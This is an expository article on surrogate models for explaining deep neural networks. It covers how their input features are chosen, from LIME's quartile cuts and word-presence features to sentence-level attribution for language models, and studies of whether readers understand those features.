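# Interpretable input features for surrogate explanations of deep networks

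## What is a surrogate model, and what does it take as input?

A deep neural network is a program that computes its answer through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers obtain the settings for those steps by training the program on examples, rather than writing them by hand. Such networks label photographs, estimate the risk of disease and help to steer cars. Even with access to all of a network's settings, often many millions of numbers, nobody can tell from reading them why it labelled one photograph "dog" and another "wolf". One remedy is a surrogate model, a second, much simpler model that imitates the network so that people can study the imitation instead.

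An alternative to using a surrogate is to use a simple model from the start. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) call this transparency, and reserve "explainability" for techniques that explain a model's predictions, usually after training. Surrogates are one such technique, and Vidal and Ferry warn that explanations of this kind can be misleading or unstable.

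### The network as a chain

Take a network that classifies photographs. Its raw input x is the picture as a list of numbers, three for every pixel (red, green and blue), so a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high gives 150,528 of them. The first layer computes many weighted sums of these numbers and passes each sum through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. Each result is an activation, the unit that produces it is a neuron, and the layer's whole list of activations is a hidden representation. The next layer repeats the procedure on that list instead of on the pixels. If h₁(x) stands for the hidden representation after the first layer and h₂(x) for the one after the second, the network is a chain:

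x → h₁(x) → h₂(x) → … → f(x)

The output f(x) is usually a list of probabilities, one per label. Explanations tend to cover one label at a time, so f(x) can stand for a single number, such as the probability of "dog". Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right often enough, but it doesn't name the values the network computes between input and output.

### Fitting a simple model to the network's answers

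Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe surrogates as models designed to "copy" another model's behaviour. To build one for a network, people run a set of inputs through the network, record its outputs, and train a simple model on those outputs instead of the true answers. This requires no access to the network's internals. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, does it in five lines of code. The code trains a network on the true labels, collects its predicted labels, and fits a decision tree, at most three levels deep, to those predictions.

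A surrogate model also has an advantage over a model trained on ordinary data, because the network can label any number of new synthetic cases. Craven and Shavlik used this advantage in the 1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their program TREPAN built a decision tree from a network's outputs and used at least 1,000 real or synthetic cases to choose each split, even though one of their data sets had only 303 patients.

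The simple model does not have to receive the same numbers as the network. Write g for the surrogate, and φ (phi) for the procedure that turns a raw input x into the quantities g takes as input, which are its features. The aim is that

g(φ(x)) ≈ f(x)

for the inputs of interest. A common way to get there is to settle on φ and on a family of simple models, and then pick the member of the family that makes the average of (f(x) − g(φ(x)))² as small as possible.

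Choosing φ and choosing g are separate decisions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the popular method LIME, separates them in its notation. The model being explained works on x, and the surrogate works on x′, a different list of zeros and ones. For a text, x′ might record which words are present, even if the classifier works on something far less readable. *LIMEtree* (2020) gives the step from x to x′ its own symbol. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) divides the procedure into three modules that can be swapped independently: φ, the sampling of inputs, and the simple model g. It treats φ as optional for tables, where g can take the columns as they are, but as required for images and text.

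The choice of φ also limits how closely any g can match the network. If two inputs have the same features, g must give them the same output, even if the network's outputs for them are very different. For example, if φ records only whether a patient is over 60, no surrogate can distinguish a 61-year-old from a 90-year-old.

### Weighted sums, trees and rules

Most surrogates take one of three forms, which a made-up example can illustrate. A network estimates the probability of heart disease from three columns of a table: age in years, blood pressure, and whether exercise brings on chest pain. Here φ turns the columns into yes-or-no features (over 60, high blood pressure, chest pain), so the raw input (67, 152, yes) becomes (1, 1, 1). The table below compares the network's output for four patients, all with high blood pressure, with the outputs of three possible surrogates.

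| Patient | Network | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60, chest pain | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | disease |
| 60 or under, chest pain | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | disease |
| Over 60, no chest pain | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | disease |
| 60 or under, no chest pain | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | no disease |

The weighted sum is 0.20 × (over 60) + 0.10 × (high blood pressure) + 0.55 × (chest pain). Chest pain adds 0.55 to the estimate, and being over 60 adds 0.20. The 0.20 is an average, because in the network being over 60 adds 0.30 for patients with chest pain and 0.10 for the others. A weighted sum cannot express an effect that depends on another feature unless it includes a term for the combination. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) notes this limitation for linear surrogates in general.

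The decision tree first checks for chest pain. If the patient has none, the estimate is 0.20. If the patient has chest pain, the tree then checks age, and the estimate is 0.90 for patients over 60 and 0.60 for those 60 or younger. A reader follows one path from top to bottom. The tree captures the combination of chest pain and age that the weighted sum missed, but it ignores age among patients without chest pain.

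A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, predict this". Mairhöfer and colleagues give "if age > 65 and weight > 50" as a typical condition. The rule in the table is more flexible, since it predicts disease if at least two of the three features are present. TREPAN used such "m-of-n" conditions for the splits in its trees. They are shorter than the equivalent conditions written with only "and" and "or". Written that way, the rule in the table would be "over 60 and high blood pressure, or over 60 and chest pain, or high blood pressure and chest pain", and the list grows quickly with more features.

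All of these forms are readable only while they stay small. Molnar and colleagues observe that a weighted sum with hundreds of features, or a very deep tree, is no longer much help. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, describes in *Annexe 3* a "seemingly unavoidable trade-off" between a surrogate simple enough for people to understand and one complex enough to represent what the original model does.

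### Local and global surrogates

A global surrogate imitates the network over a whole set of inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one input. The weighted sum in the heart example is global because it uses a single weight for age for all four patients. A local surrogate for the 67-year-old with chest pain, built using only patients much like her, would give age a weight of about 0.30. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes a global surrogate as "potentially smoothing away distinct regimes", and the averaged weight of 0.20 is a small example. The local surrogate avoids this averaging but doesn't show how the network treats patients without chest pain. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa.

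The procedure for a local surrogate differs only in that, before fitting, one generates inputs around the case of interest (at random in *ReasonX*) and collects the network's outputs for them.

Whether a surrogate looks good can depend on the size of the neighbourhood in which it is tested. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on a toy problem with two input numbers, and picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided between two classes. Around each point, Burger scattered 3,000 random inputs, fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) to the network's decisions, and tested it on 4,500 new inputs. The squared difference between the two models' probabilities averaged 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094, about twice as much, within a distance of 0.3 from the chosen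 point. Only about 4 per cent of the test inputs fall within that distance at that amount of scatter, so a poor match near the chosen point barely changes the overall average. Burger's points all lay on the boundary between the classes, where a network's output often changes fastest, so the contrast may well be milder elsewhere.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Burger's gap measures fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's, whereas accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the true answers. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) shows that the same scores can be used for both, with the network's outputs replacing the true answers when measuring fidelity.

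For the third patient in the table, the rule predicts "disease", while the network's output of 0.25 counts as "no disease". This is a failure of fidelity, even if she does have heart disease and the rule is right about her while the network is wrong. A surrogate with high fidelity reproduces the network's errors, which is useful to anyone looking for them.

For labels, fidelity is the percentage of cases on which the surrogate and the network agree. For numerical outputs, a common score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the two models' outputs to the variance of the network's outputs. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does only as well as always predicting the network's average output.

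In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured both fidelity and accuracy on a data set of medical insurance costs. The network had two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 neurons, and output a single number. A weighted sum fitted to the network's outputs matched them with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, this surrogate scored 0.67 and the network scored 0.87. A weighted sum trained directly on the true costs scored 0.78, so it was the better of the two weighted sums for predicting costs. The surrogate was still the right one to use for understanding how the network behaves, because it was fitted to the network's outputs.

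This result comes from one data set and one small network, and imitating a network can also make a surrogate more accurate. On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the network classified 84.5 per cent of the test cases correctly. TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 94.1 per cent of the cases and was correct on 81.8 per cent, whereas C4.5, a standard program for growing trees from data, reached 71.0 per cent without using the network. In both results, a surrogate's agreement with the network and its accuracy have to be measured separately.

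High fidelity means only that a surrogate's outputs closely match those of the original model. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of imitating random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, and warn that a surrogate can reproduce a forest's predictions while relying on different variables. The same is true of surrogates for deep networks.

### Where the features come from

For the heart patients, φ was easy to choose because the table's columns already had names. The 150,528 numbers in a photograph have no names, so φ's features have to come from somewhere else.

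*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods for making neural networks safer in uses such as automated driving. Gesina Schwalbe wrote its section on surrogates, which she also calls interpretable proxies. She divides their input features into those taken directly from the network's input, intermediate output or final output, and those that have to be extracted automatically. When features are taken directly, φ does little more than select them. It might pass on some columns of a table, the probabilities the network gives for other labels, or a list of detected objects that one stage of a driving system hands to the next.

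Schwalbe gives two examples of extraction, superpixels and concept vectors. Superpixels, which LIME uses, are patches of neighbouring pixels grouped by similar colour. They are computed from the picture alone, and φ(x) records which patches are present and which are blanked out. Concept vectors are found in a hidden representation. A concept is a property people can name, such as "striped", and its concept vector is a direction in the hidden representation along which one can measure how strongly the property is present. Here φ(x) is a list of these measurements, one per concept.

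The source of the input features determines how much of the network's computation the surrogate has to imitate. With table columns or superpixels, φ does not use the network, so g must approximate the whole computation from x to f(x). With concept vectors, the network still runs up to the layer where the concepts are measured, and g replaces only what comes after. Building the surrogate then requires access to the network's internals, which superpixels do not need. Schwalbe also classifies surrogate methods by whether they need full, partial or no access to the internals, but she considers the need for interpretable features a greater restriction on their use.

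## Why must a surrogate's features be interpretable?

A feature is interpretable if the intended reader knows what it means and can reason about its value. Schwalbe, in the survey by Houben and colleagues, writes that weighted sums and rules are interpretable only if their features are. A surrogate explains a network through statements about features. A weighted sum gives each feature a weight, a decision tree tests features at its branches, and a rule sets conditions on them. A reader who doesn't know what the features mean can't understand these statements, even if the surrogate is short and closely matches the network.

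### The same formula with and without names

Suppose a network predicts the top speed of cars in kilometres per hour, and a surrogate matches it closely with this weighted sum:

speed = 160 + 0.5 × x12 − 0.02 × x31

The name "x12" comes from *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022), where it stands for a feature that helps a model predict but that people cannot understand. For a car with x12 = 150 and x31 = 1,500, the surrogate gives 160 + 75 − 30 = 205. A reader can check that sum and work out that raising x12 by 20 would add 10, but cannot judge whether the formula is a sensible way to estimate a car's speed or an accident of the training data.

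If x12 is now horsepower and x31 is the weight in kilograms, the arithmetic is the same, but the reader can look up both values for a real car. More power should make a car faster and more weight should make it slower, so both signs are as expected. A minus sign in front of horsepower would be a reason to distrust the network. An engineer who designed x12 and remembers what it measures could have made these checks on the original formula, so whether a feature is interpretable depends on the reader.

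*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes the two abilities in this example. A model has "simulatability" if a person can take its inputs and settings and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It has "decomposability" if each input, setting and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton notes that this second requirement rules out some models with anonymous or highly engineered features. The formula over x12 and x31 has simulatability but not decomposability.

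Later papers define the same terms differently. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts a model as simulatable only if it is also decomposable, so under its definitions the formula over x12 is neither. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies models by Lipton's terms, but for decomposability it requires only that people can analyse a model's components independently. The formula over x12 could arguably meet that weaker requirement.

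Lipton also warns against relying too much on decomposability, because a weight can mislead even when the feature's meaning is clear. In his example, vaccination may have a positive weight in a model of flu risk if the model has no features for old age, infancy or weak immunity, because vaccination can then indicate that a person is old or frail. Adding those features may turn the weight negative. Interpretable features are therefore necessary but not sufficient for reading a weighted sum correctly.

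### Can a picture replace a name?

People sometimes grasp a feature by looking at it, without any name. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, relied on this. They used a neural network to help train a decision tree on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. At each branching point, where an ordinary tree would test a single feature, theirs applies a filter, which is a grid of weights with one weight for every pixel. For an image x, branching point i computes

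pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

Here x·wᵢ multiplies each pixel by its weight in the filter wᵢ and sums the results, bᵢ is a constant, and β sets how sharp the decision is. The function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, giving the probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each end point of the tree stores a fixed list of probabilities for the ten digits. The tree's output is the list at the end point the image is most likely to reach, and the explanation is the sequence of filters on the path there, with the branch taken at each. Averaging over all the end points would be slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then involve every filter in the tree, which for a tree eight decisions deep means 255 filters instead of eight.

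A weighted sum of several hundred pixels can be an interpretable feature if its weights are printed as an image, because each filter then appears as a single shape. As a list of numbers, the same weights would be uninterpretable. At one branching point, where only the digits 3 and 8 are still possible, the filter responds to ink in the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. Anyone who sees the image can describe this in words. Frosst and Hinton did something similar with the board game Connect Four, where they saw that the tree's first filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre.

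In both cases, a position in the grid has a stable meaning. A square on a game board is always the same square, and the MNIST digits are centred and roughly equal in size. Ordinary photographs lack this property. Frosst and Hinton also tried a data set that describes capital letters by numerical measurements, and with help from neural networks the tree's accuracy rose from 78.0 to 81.0 per cent. But they do not interpret this tree's filters, and they say they concentrated on spatial data "for the sake of visualization".

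Even for digits, there is little evidence that people can read the filters. Frosst and Hinton interpreted the filters themselves and report no test with other readers. Telling a 3 from an 8 is also an easier case than sorting all ten digits, which the filter at the top of the tree has to do. They describe no comparable shape for that filter.

The tree was also less accurate than the network, classifying 96.76 per cent of the test digits correctly compared with 99.21 per cent. A tree trained without the network's predictions reached 94.45 per cent. The first tree's fidelity to the network is unknown, because it was trained on a mix of the network's predictions and the true labels, and the paper gives only accuracy.

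### Why a location is not enough

Many explanations of image classifiers highlight the part of the picture that mattered most, but a highlight shows only a location. In Schwalbe's example, a network labels a person as asleep because the eyes are closed. A highlight can mark the eyes, but it would look the same if the network had relied on the eyes being open. A surrogate can attribute the label to the eyes being closed only if "eyes closed" is one of its features.

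Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, collect further cases in which a highlight leaves out the reason:

- **Quantity.** A wheel rim passes inspection because all its blowholes, which are small cavities in the metal, measure less than half a millimetre. Highlighting the blowholes does not show this, and could even suggest that they are the problem.
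- **Negation.** A classifier decides that a person is not a terrorist because the person holds no weapon. A highlight can only mark what is there, such as a flower in the person's hand.
- **Spatial relation.** Windows one above another suggest a tower, and windows side by side suggest a bungalow. A highlight covers the windows in either case.

A set of test images built around the last problem contains faces whose eyes, nose and mouth are either in their normal places or mixed up. The network has to tell the two groups apart. Both groups contain the same kinds of parts, so highlighting the parts cannot explain the difference.

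Even a weighted sum can express a reason that involves quantity or negation if it has the right features. A feature called "holds a weapon" can take the value 0, whereas superpixels cannot represent a missing weapon because they are patches of what the picture contains. The size of the largest blowhole, in millimetres, is an ordinary numerical feature. Spatial relations are harder, because "above" connects two objects. The surrogate needs either a ready-made feature such as "windows stacked vertically" or a form of rule that can refer to several objects and the relations between them. Rabold and colleagues use such rules and point out that they need inputs like "this part is a nose" and "this part is left of that one", which a list of pixels does not contain.

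The choice of features determines which reasons an explanation can include. In *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, Sokol and Flach (2024) argue that, for surrogates in general, the features determine both the question an explanation answers and its complexity, and that developers can adjust them to suit a particular audience. In their view, most developers neglect this choice and reuse the default features of earlier methods, which can make an otherwise sound surrogate unreliable.

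### What makes a feature interpretable?

Researchers often call for interpretable features without defining them. Zytek, Arnaldo and their co-authors searched 19 conferences and journals for papers published since 2015 that mention both machine learning and interpretable features, and found 106. Only 30 of these gave any definition, even a brief one. Seven of the 30 counted a feature as interpretable if people had selected or designed it, or if it resembled features that people choose. Forty-nine papers, including some of the 30, proposed methods for producing interpretable features, but only 18 of the 49 defined the term concretely. Only one paper measured the interpretability of features directly in a user study.

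Zytek and colleagues propose a list of properties instead of a single definition. They drew it from their work with child-welfare staff, teachers of online courses, security analysts, heart surgeons and satellite operators. Six of the properties matter most to readers who are not machine-learning specialists.

| Property | What it requires | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes the reader knows | age | x12 |
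| Human-worded | The phrasing the reader would naturally use | gender: male | gender is male: TRUE |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity the reader can reason about | horsepower | logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | A reason to expect a link with the outcome | horsepower, for top speed | colour, for top speed |
| Trackable | A clear path back to the raw data | yearly miles travelled | a "quality" score of unknown origin |
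| Simulatable | Enough information to recompute the value | total miles travelled per year | yearly miles travelled |

The last two rows differ by a few words. "Yearly miles travelled" clearly comes from mileage records, but it could be a total, an average or a trend, so a reader could not recompute it.

The child-welfare project shows why readable wording is not enough. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a county in Colorado where social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A model gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The researchers worked with 19 social workers and supervisors for a year and tested ways of showing how much each feature had contributed to a score.

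The model was itself a weighted sum, trained on 461 features that people had designed and described in ordinary language. It needed no surrogate, so poor fidelity could not have caused the staff's confusion and distrust. The 2022 paper reports that most of it came from the features, more than from the model or the type of explanation. Some of the wording was awkward, as in "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and staff preferred statements such as "the child has no siblings". Other features were clear but seemed unrelated to risk. One expert saw that missing birth dates for both parents had lowered a score, and commented "which I can't imagine is protective". The paper gives no count of such complaints, so "most" is the researchers' judgement. The examples do show that features described in plain language can still confuse readers.

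The comment about birth dates also shows that "meaningful" is a different kind of requirement from the others. The expert understood the statement but found it implausible. An implausible statement is useful to someone checking the model, because it may reveal that the model relies on a quirk of the records. A surrogate built only from features that seem sensible would hide such reliance. A surrogate meant for finding a network's faults should therefore use understandable features, including ones that look irrelevant. Zytek and colleagues warn that a model restricted to features people find meaningful could miss real patterns that nobody expected.

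Different readers also want features processed to different degrees. In online education, the most useful features were broad concepts such as "participation", which combines hours of video watched with number of homework attempts. The security analysts found the original network logs more useful than the model's summary features, because they needed to see which internet addresses a suspicious computer had contacted. Clinicians likewise often preferred a patient's full pulse recording to its average.

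### Turning model features back into readable ones

Often the developers start with readable features and make them unreadable while preparing the data. Many models work better when all columns have a similar scale, so developers subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread. Suppose the cars in the earlier example have an average of 120 horsepower with a standard deviation of 40, and an average weight of 1,400 kilograms with a standard deviation of 200. A car with 150 horsepower then has the value 0.75, a weight of 1,500 kilograms becomes 0.5, and the surrogate turns into

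speed = 192 + 20 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.5 = 205

The prediction has not changed, but a driver would hardly recognise 0.75 as an engine's power. This is easy to fix because horsepower adds 15 to the predicted speed, compared with the average car, whichever scale one uses. The explanation can keep that contribution and show "150 horsepower" beside it.

*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents software that makes such repairs automatically. Another common step replaces a category with several yes-or-no columns, such as "fuel is petrol", "fuel is diesel" and "fuel is electric". The software adds up these columns' contributions and reports a single contribution for "fuel". Other steps cannot be undone. If developers have merged several columns into one total before training, nobody can divide the total's contribution among the original columns.

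Some changes that help readers also discard information. Grouping elevations into zones such as "foothills" and "subalpine" hides any differences within a zone, whereas reversing a change of scale loses nothing. The 2022 paper points out that developers could exploit this loss. In its example, a model that predicts reoffending raises a person's risk score for being black, and the developer includes race in a feature called "socioeconomic factors". The resulting explanation is in plain English but hides the effect of race.

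### Tests with readers

Zytek, Wang and their co-authors also tested whether the repairs help. They recruited 94 people online and showed them explanations of two models, one that predicts California house prices and one that predicts whether students will pass a course. The explanations listed each feature's contribution, with the features in either the model's format or a readable one. The models and the explanation method stayed the same, so any difference came from the features' format.

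Among the 28 participants with little experience of data and no background in real estate, the readable versions scored an average of 3.06 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 2.40 for the model-format versions. Of the 23 people who explained what made a model-format version less useful, 21 mentioned trouble with the features or their rescaled values. One asked, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" Seven comments on the readable versions criticized the model's reasoning, such as the weight it gave to local income, compared with one on the model-format versions. This is a good sign because participants had to follow the reasoning to criticize it.

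The 36 participants who were used to working with data, but not in real estate, had the opposite preference, rating the readable versions 2.73 and the model-format versions 3.01. People who had worked in real estate rated the readable versions slightly higher, at 2.88 against 2.72, but some misread them. A readable feature can still mislead people who have the wrong unit in mind. Each row of the housing data describes a whole block, and one participant could not understand how a house could have 190 bedrooms.

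*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a questionnaire for measuring how well people think they understand a feature. Each of the 1,440 participants rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, such as cholesterol, debt and a personality score. The answers fell into two related but distinct groups, one about what a feature means and how it is measured, and the other about its relation to the outcome. A model that treated understanding as a single quantity fitted the answers much worse. This supports the distinction between "understandable" and "meaningful" features, although the questions about the outcome measure approval as well as understanding. For example, one asks whether it is fair for the feature to influence the outcome, and a loan applicant could understand why a bank uses postcodes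 but still consider it unfair.

The same team then used the questionnaire to choose features. In a first trial, *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), the researchers judged the explanations themselves. The follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), added a user study in September 2026. The researchers trained random forests to predict which customers would leave a telephone company and which patients smoked. For each task, one forest used the five most informative features, and the other used the five that people had rated easiest to understand among the eight or nine most informative. In the smoking task, the second forest used age and weight instead of two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine.

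Sixty people saw pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. They picked the version with the easier features in 185 of 300 choices for the telephone data and 200 of 300 for the medical data. Another 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with the easier features scored only 1.03 and 0.08 points higher, and neither difference was statistically significant. The two results are compatible because side-by-side comparison is a more sensitive test, but together they suggest a modest benefit. Both studies measured how well people felt they understood the explanations. Neither tested whether participants could use an explanation, for instance to predict the model's answer for a new case.

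Using the easier features barely changed accuracy. Averaged over smokers and non-smokers, the forest with the easier features was right 75.5 per cent of the time, and the other forest was right 75.4 per cent of the time. Keeping explanations short seems to have reduced accuracy more. A forest with all 24 medical features reached 83.1 per cent, even though the researchers had not tuned its settings as they had for the smaller forests.

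## When do a network's inputs and outputs already supply the features?

A surrogate can use a table's columns unchanged if they have readable names. LIME still converts each numerical column into a yes-or-no feature by default. This puts all the features on one scale so that readers can compare their weights, but it also changes what the weights mean.

### Cutting columns into ranges

LIME first cuts each column at its quartiles, the three values that divide the training data into four groups of equal size. Suppose the quartiles of the heart patients' ages are 48, 56 and 64. For a patient aged 52, the feature is then "age 48 to 55", which is 1 for anyone in that range and 0 for everyone else.

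Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, describe the remaining steps. For each made-up patient, LIME picks one of the four ranges at random in every column and draws a number from it. It runs these patients through the network and records, for each column, whether the made-up patient's value falls in the same range as the real patient's. It then fits a weighted sum of these records to the network's outputs, giving more influence to made-up patients closer to the real one. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly that influence fades with distance.

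The value 0 is ambiguous because it covers values both below and above the range. Sokol and Flach give the example of a product with 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams. If the feature is "same sugar content as this product", sugar-free products and pure sugar both get the value 0. A range such as 40 to 80 grams has the same problem.

Suppose a network's risk estimate rises steadily with age, averaging 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in the four age ranges. Suppose also that age is the explanation's only feature, that each range has the same number of made-up patients, and that they all count equally. The weight for age is then the average output in the range of the patient being explained, minus the average output outside that range.

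| Patient's age | Average inside the range | Average outside | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 48 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 48 to 55 | 0.20 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| 56 to 63 | 0.30 | 0.23 | +0.07 |
| 64 or over | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |

The network treats age the same way throughout, yet the weight is negative for a 52-year-old patient and positive for a 60-year-old. The explanation is correct, but the negative weight does not mean that growing older lowers the estimate.

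Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar problem in a case that ought to be easy, where the model is itself a weighted sum. Their formula for the average weight that LIME gives to column j reduces to

weight = aⱼ × (average of column j inside the range − average outside it)

Here aⱼ is the model's own weight for the column, and both averages count nearby cases more heavily. By this formula, a column that the model doesn't use gets a weight of zero, and with enough made-up cases the explanation barely changes between runs.

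But the bracket can differ from column to column. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both columns matter equally, LIME gave weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the second weight became zero, because at that setting the two averages for x₂ coincide. A reader of that explanation would conclude that the model does not use x₂. The exact figures do not apply to LIME as people usually run it, because the standard software measures distance between the lists of ones and zeros instead of between the original numbers.

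Sokol and Flach add that the weights depend on how many made-up cases fall in each range, so anyone who controls the sample can change the explanation without changing the network or the cuts. Sokol and Flach recommend placing the cuts where the network's outputs change, which a decision tree does automatically. On a data set of Boston house prices, quartile cuts sorted the houses into 441 combinations of ranges, while a tree with 80 leaves produced groups with more uniform prices. On a diabetes data set, the tree needed 224 leaves, compared with 428 combinations. The experiment involved no network, so the groups were uniform in the true answers rather than in a network's outputs. Even a tree with 80 leaves is too large to read.

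Cutting numeric columns into ranges also adds randomness. "Not 48 to 55" doesn't specify an age, so LIME has to draw one at random before it can run the network. Sokol and colleagues suggest generating complete table rows first and converting them afterwards, which avoids this draw. The rows then have to lie close to the case of interest, because the ranges no longer keep the sample local. A small decision tree fitted to the original columns needs no conversion.

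### Words, sentences and prompts

For text, the usual features record which words are present. To explain why a network rates a film review as positive, LIME deletes words from the review at random, runs the shortened versions through the network, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Sokol and Flach consider text the easiest data to explain this way, because a text classifier can process a sentence with a word missing, while an image classifier needs a value for every pixel.

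Negation is a problem because the effect of one word depends on another. Suppose a network gives the following probabilities that a review is positive:

| Words kept | Network | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| "good" only | 0.90 | 0.725 |
| "not" only | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.675 |

The best weighted sum gives "not" a weight of −0.45 and "good" a weight of 0.05, so "good" seems hardly to matter. Yet "good" adds 0.40 to the output when it stands alone and subtracts 0.30 after "not". Treating "not good" as one feature solves this problem. Deleting the phrase raises the output from 0.10 to 0.50, so its weight is −0.40.

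Features that record only word presence also lose word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a global surrogate built on word presence must give them the same output. A local surrogate for one of the sentences is fitted only to versions with words deleted, never rearranged, so it cannot show whether the order mattered. The scheme that Sokol and colleagues describe also has only one feature for each distinct word, so a "not" at the start of a review and another at the end can only be removed together. Sokol and Flach suggest adding features for short sequences of words.

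Large language models make the choice of unit harder. They receive text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a fragment such as "ness" means little by itself. Prompts can also be long. *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions* (2025), which uses prompts of about 500 tokens to describe road crashes, rejects tokens as features for two reasons. First, its Shapley values would take too much computation, because they average a feature's effect over the possible combinations of the other features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added token. Second, blanking out single tokens can change the meaning of the remaining text.

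Whole paragraphs would be too coarse as features, since one paragraph mixes details about the driver and the vehicle. The researchers instead split the prompts at commas and full stops and had another language model, GPT-4o, sort the pieces into labelled groups. The resulting features are readable, but their boundaries depend on how this second model grouped the pieces.

Other recent work bases its features on the structure of the task. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) groups the tokens of a programming request into units such as the task description, the rule about upper and lower case, and the definition of a vowel. Practitioners found the explanations meaningful and felt more confident in judging the model's answers, but this does not show that they judged the answers better. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) measures feature importance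 for language models that classify financial records. The columns of the original table are an obvious choice of unit in such prompts, even though the model receives them as text.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose whether to divide a prompt into words, sentences, paragraphs or phrases they select. The tool then deletes pieces at random, asks the language model for ten answers to each version, and fits a weighted sum to the share of answers that contain, say, "no". In the paper's example, GPT-4o-mini correctly advises against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare, because the customer does not want raw meat. With sentences as features, the two relevant sentences had the highest weights, but a developer could not tell which part of each mattered. After the developer separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", the explanation showed that they contributed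 strongly.

The explanation's score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues call this score fidelity. It measures how quickly deleting the pieces in order of importance changes the model's answer, and how quickly putting them back restores it, which is narrower than agreement between a surrogate and a model. The developer also chose the phrases after seeing which sentences mattered. A high score therefore confirms that the phrases matter, but another way of dividing the prompt might have scored just as high.

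In a small user study, ten people made explanations with the tool, and four experts compared these with the output of two automatic methods. The experts preferred the handmade explanations 64 per cent of the time, compared with 28 and 8 per cent for the automatic ones. The advantage was largest for questions that require combining several facts, where people divided the text into sensible clauses and the automatic methods produced odd fragments. However, someone has to divide every prompt by hand. Participants without machine learning experience rated the tool's ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those with experience.

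The sentences in a prompt and reply can serve as features without further work. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) use them as the standard unit in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They argue that a sentence expresses a complete thought, while a token is ambiguous outside its sentence. Their surrogate is a neural network trained on a language model's past answers to score how well the sentences of a prompt fit the sentences of a reply. A second, smaller network then learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a chosen part of the reply. Neither network is readable, so the explanation consists only of the selected sentences, without a formula or rule that relates them to the answer.

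Once trained, this method does not query the language model again, which saves money but weakens the evidence. Deleting a sentence and querying the model again shows whether the answer depends on that sentence, but a good fit between two sentences might mean only that they share a topic. Rezaee and colleagues train their surrogate on deliberately mismatched pieces to discourage such shortcuts, and they describe the method as observational, not causal.

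### Pictures drawn by a simulator

The pixels of a photograph do not come with readable names, but the settings of a program that draws pictures do. Engineers who build cameras to monitor drivers often train their networks partly on computer-generated faces, and for each of these they know exactly how far the head is turned and where the light comes from. If s stands for the settings and r(s) for the picture the simulator draws from them, one can fit a surrogate so that

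g(s) ≈ f(r(s))

The network receives only the picture, and the surrogate receives only the settings.

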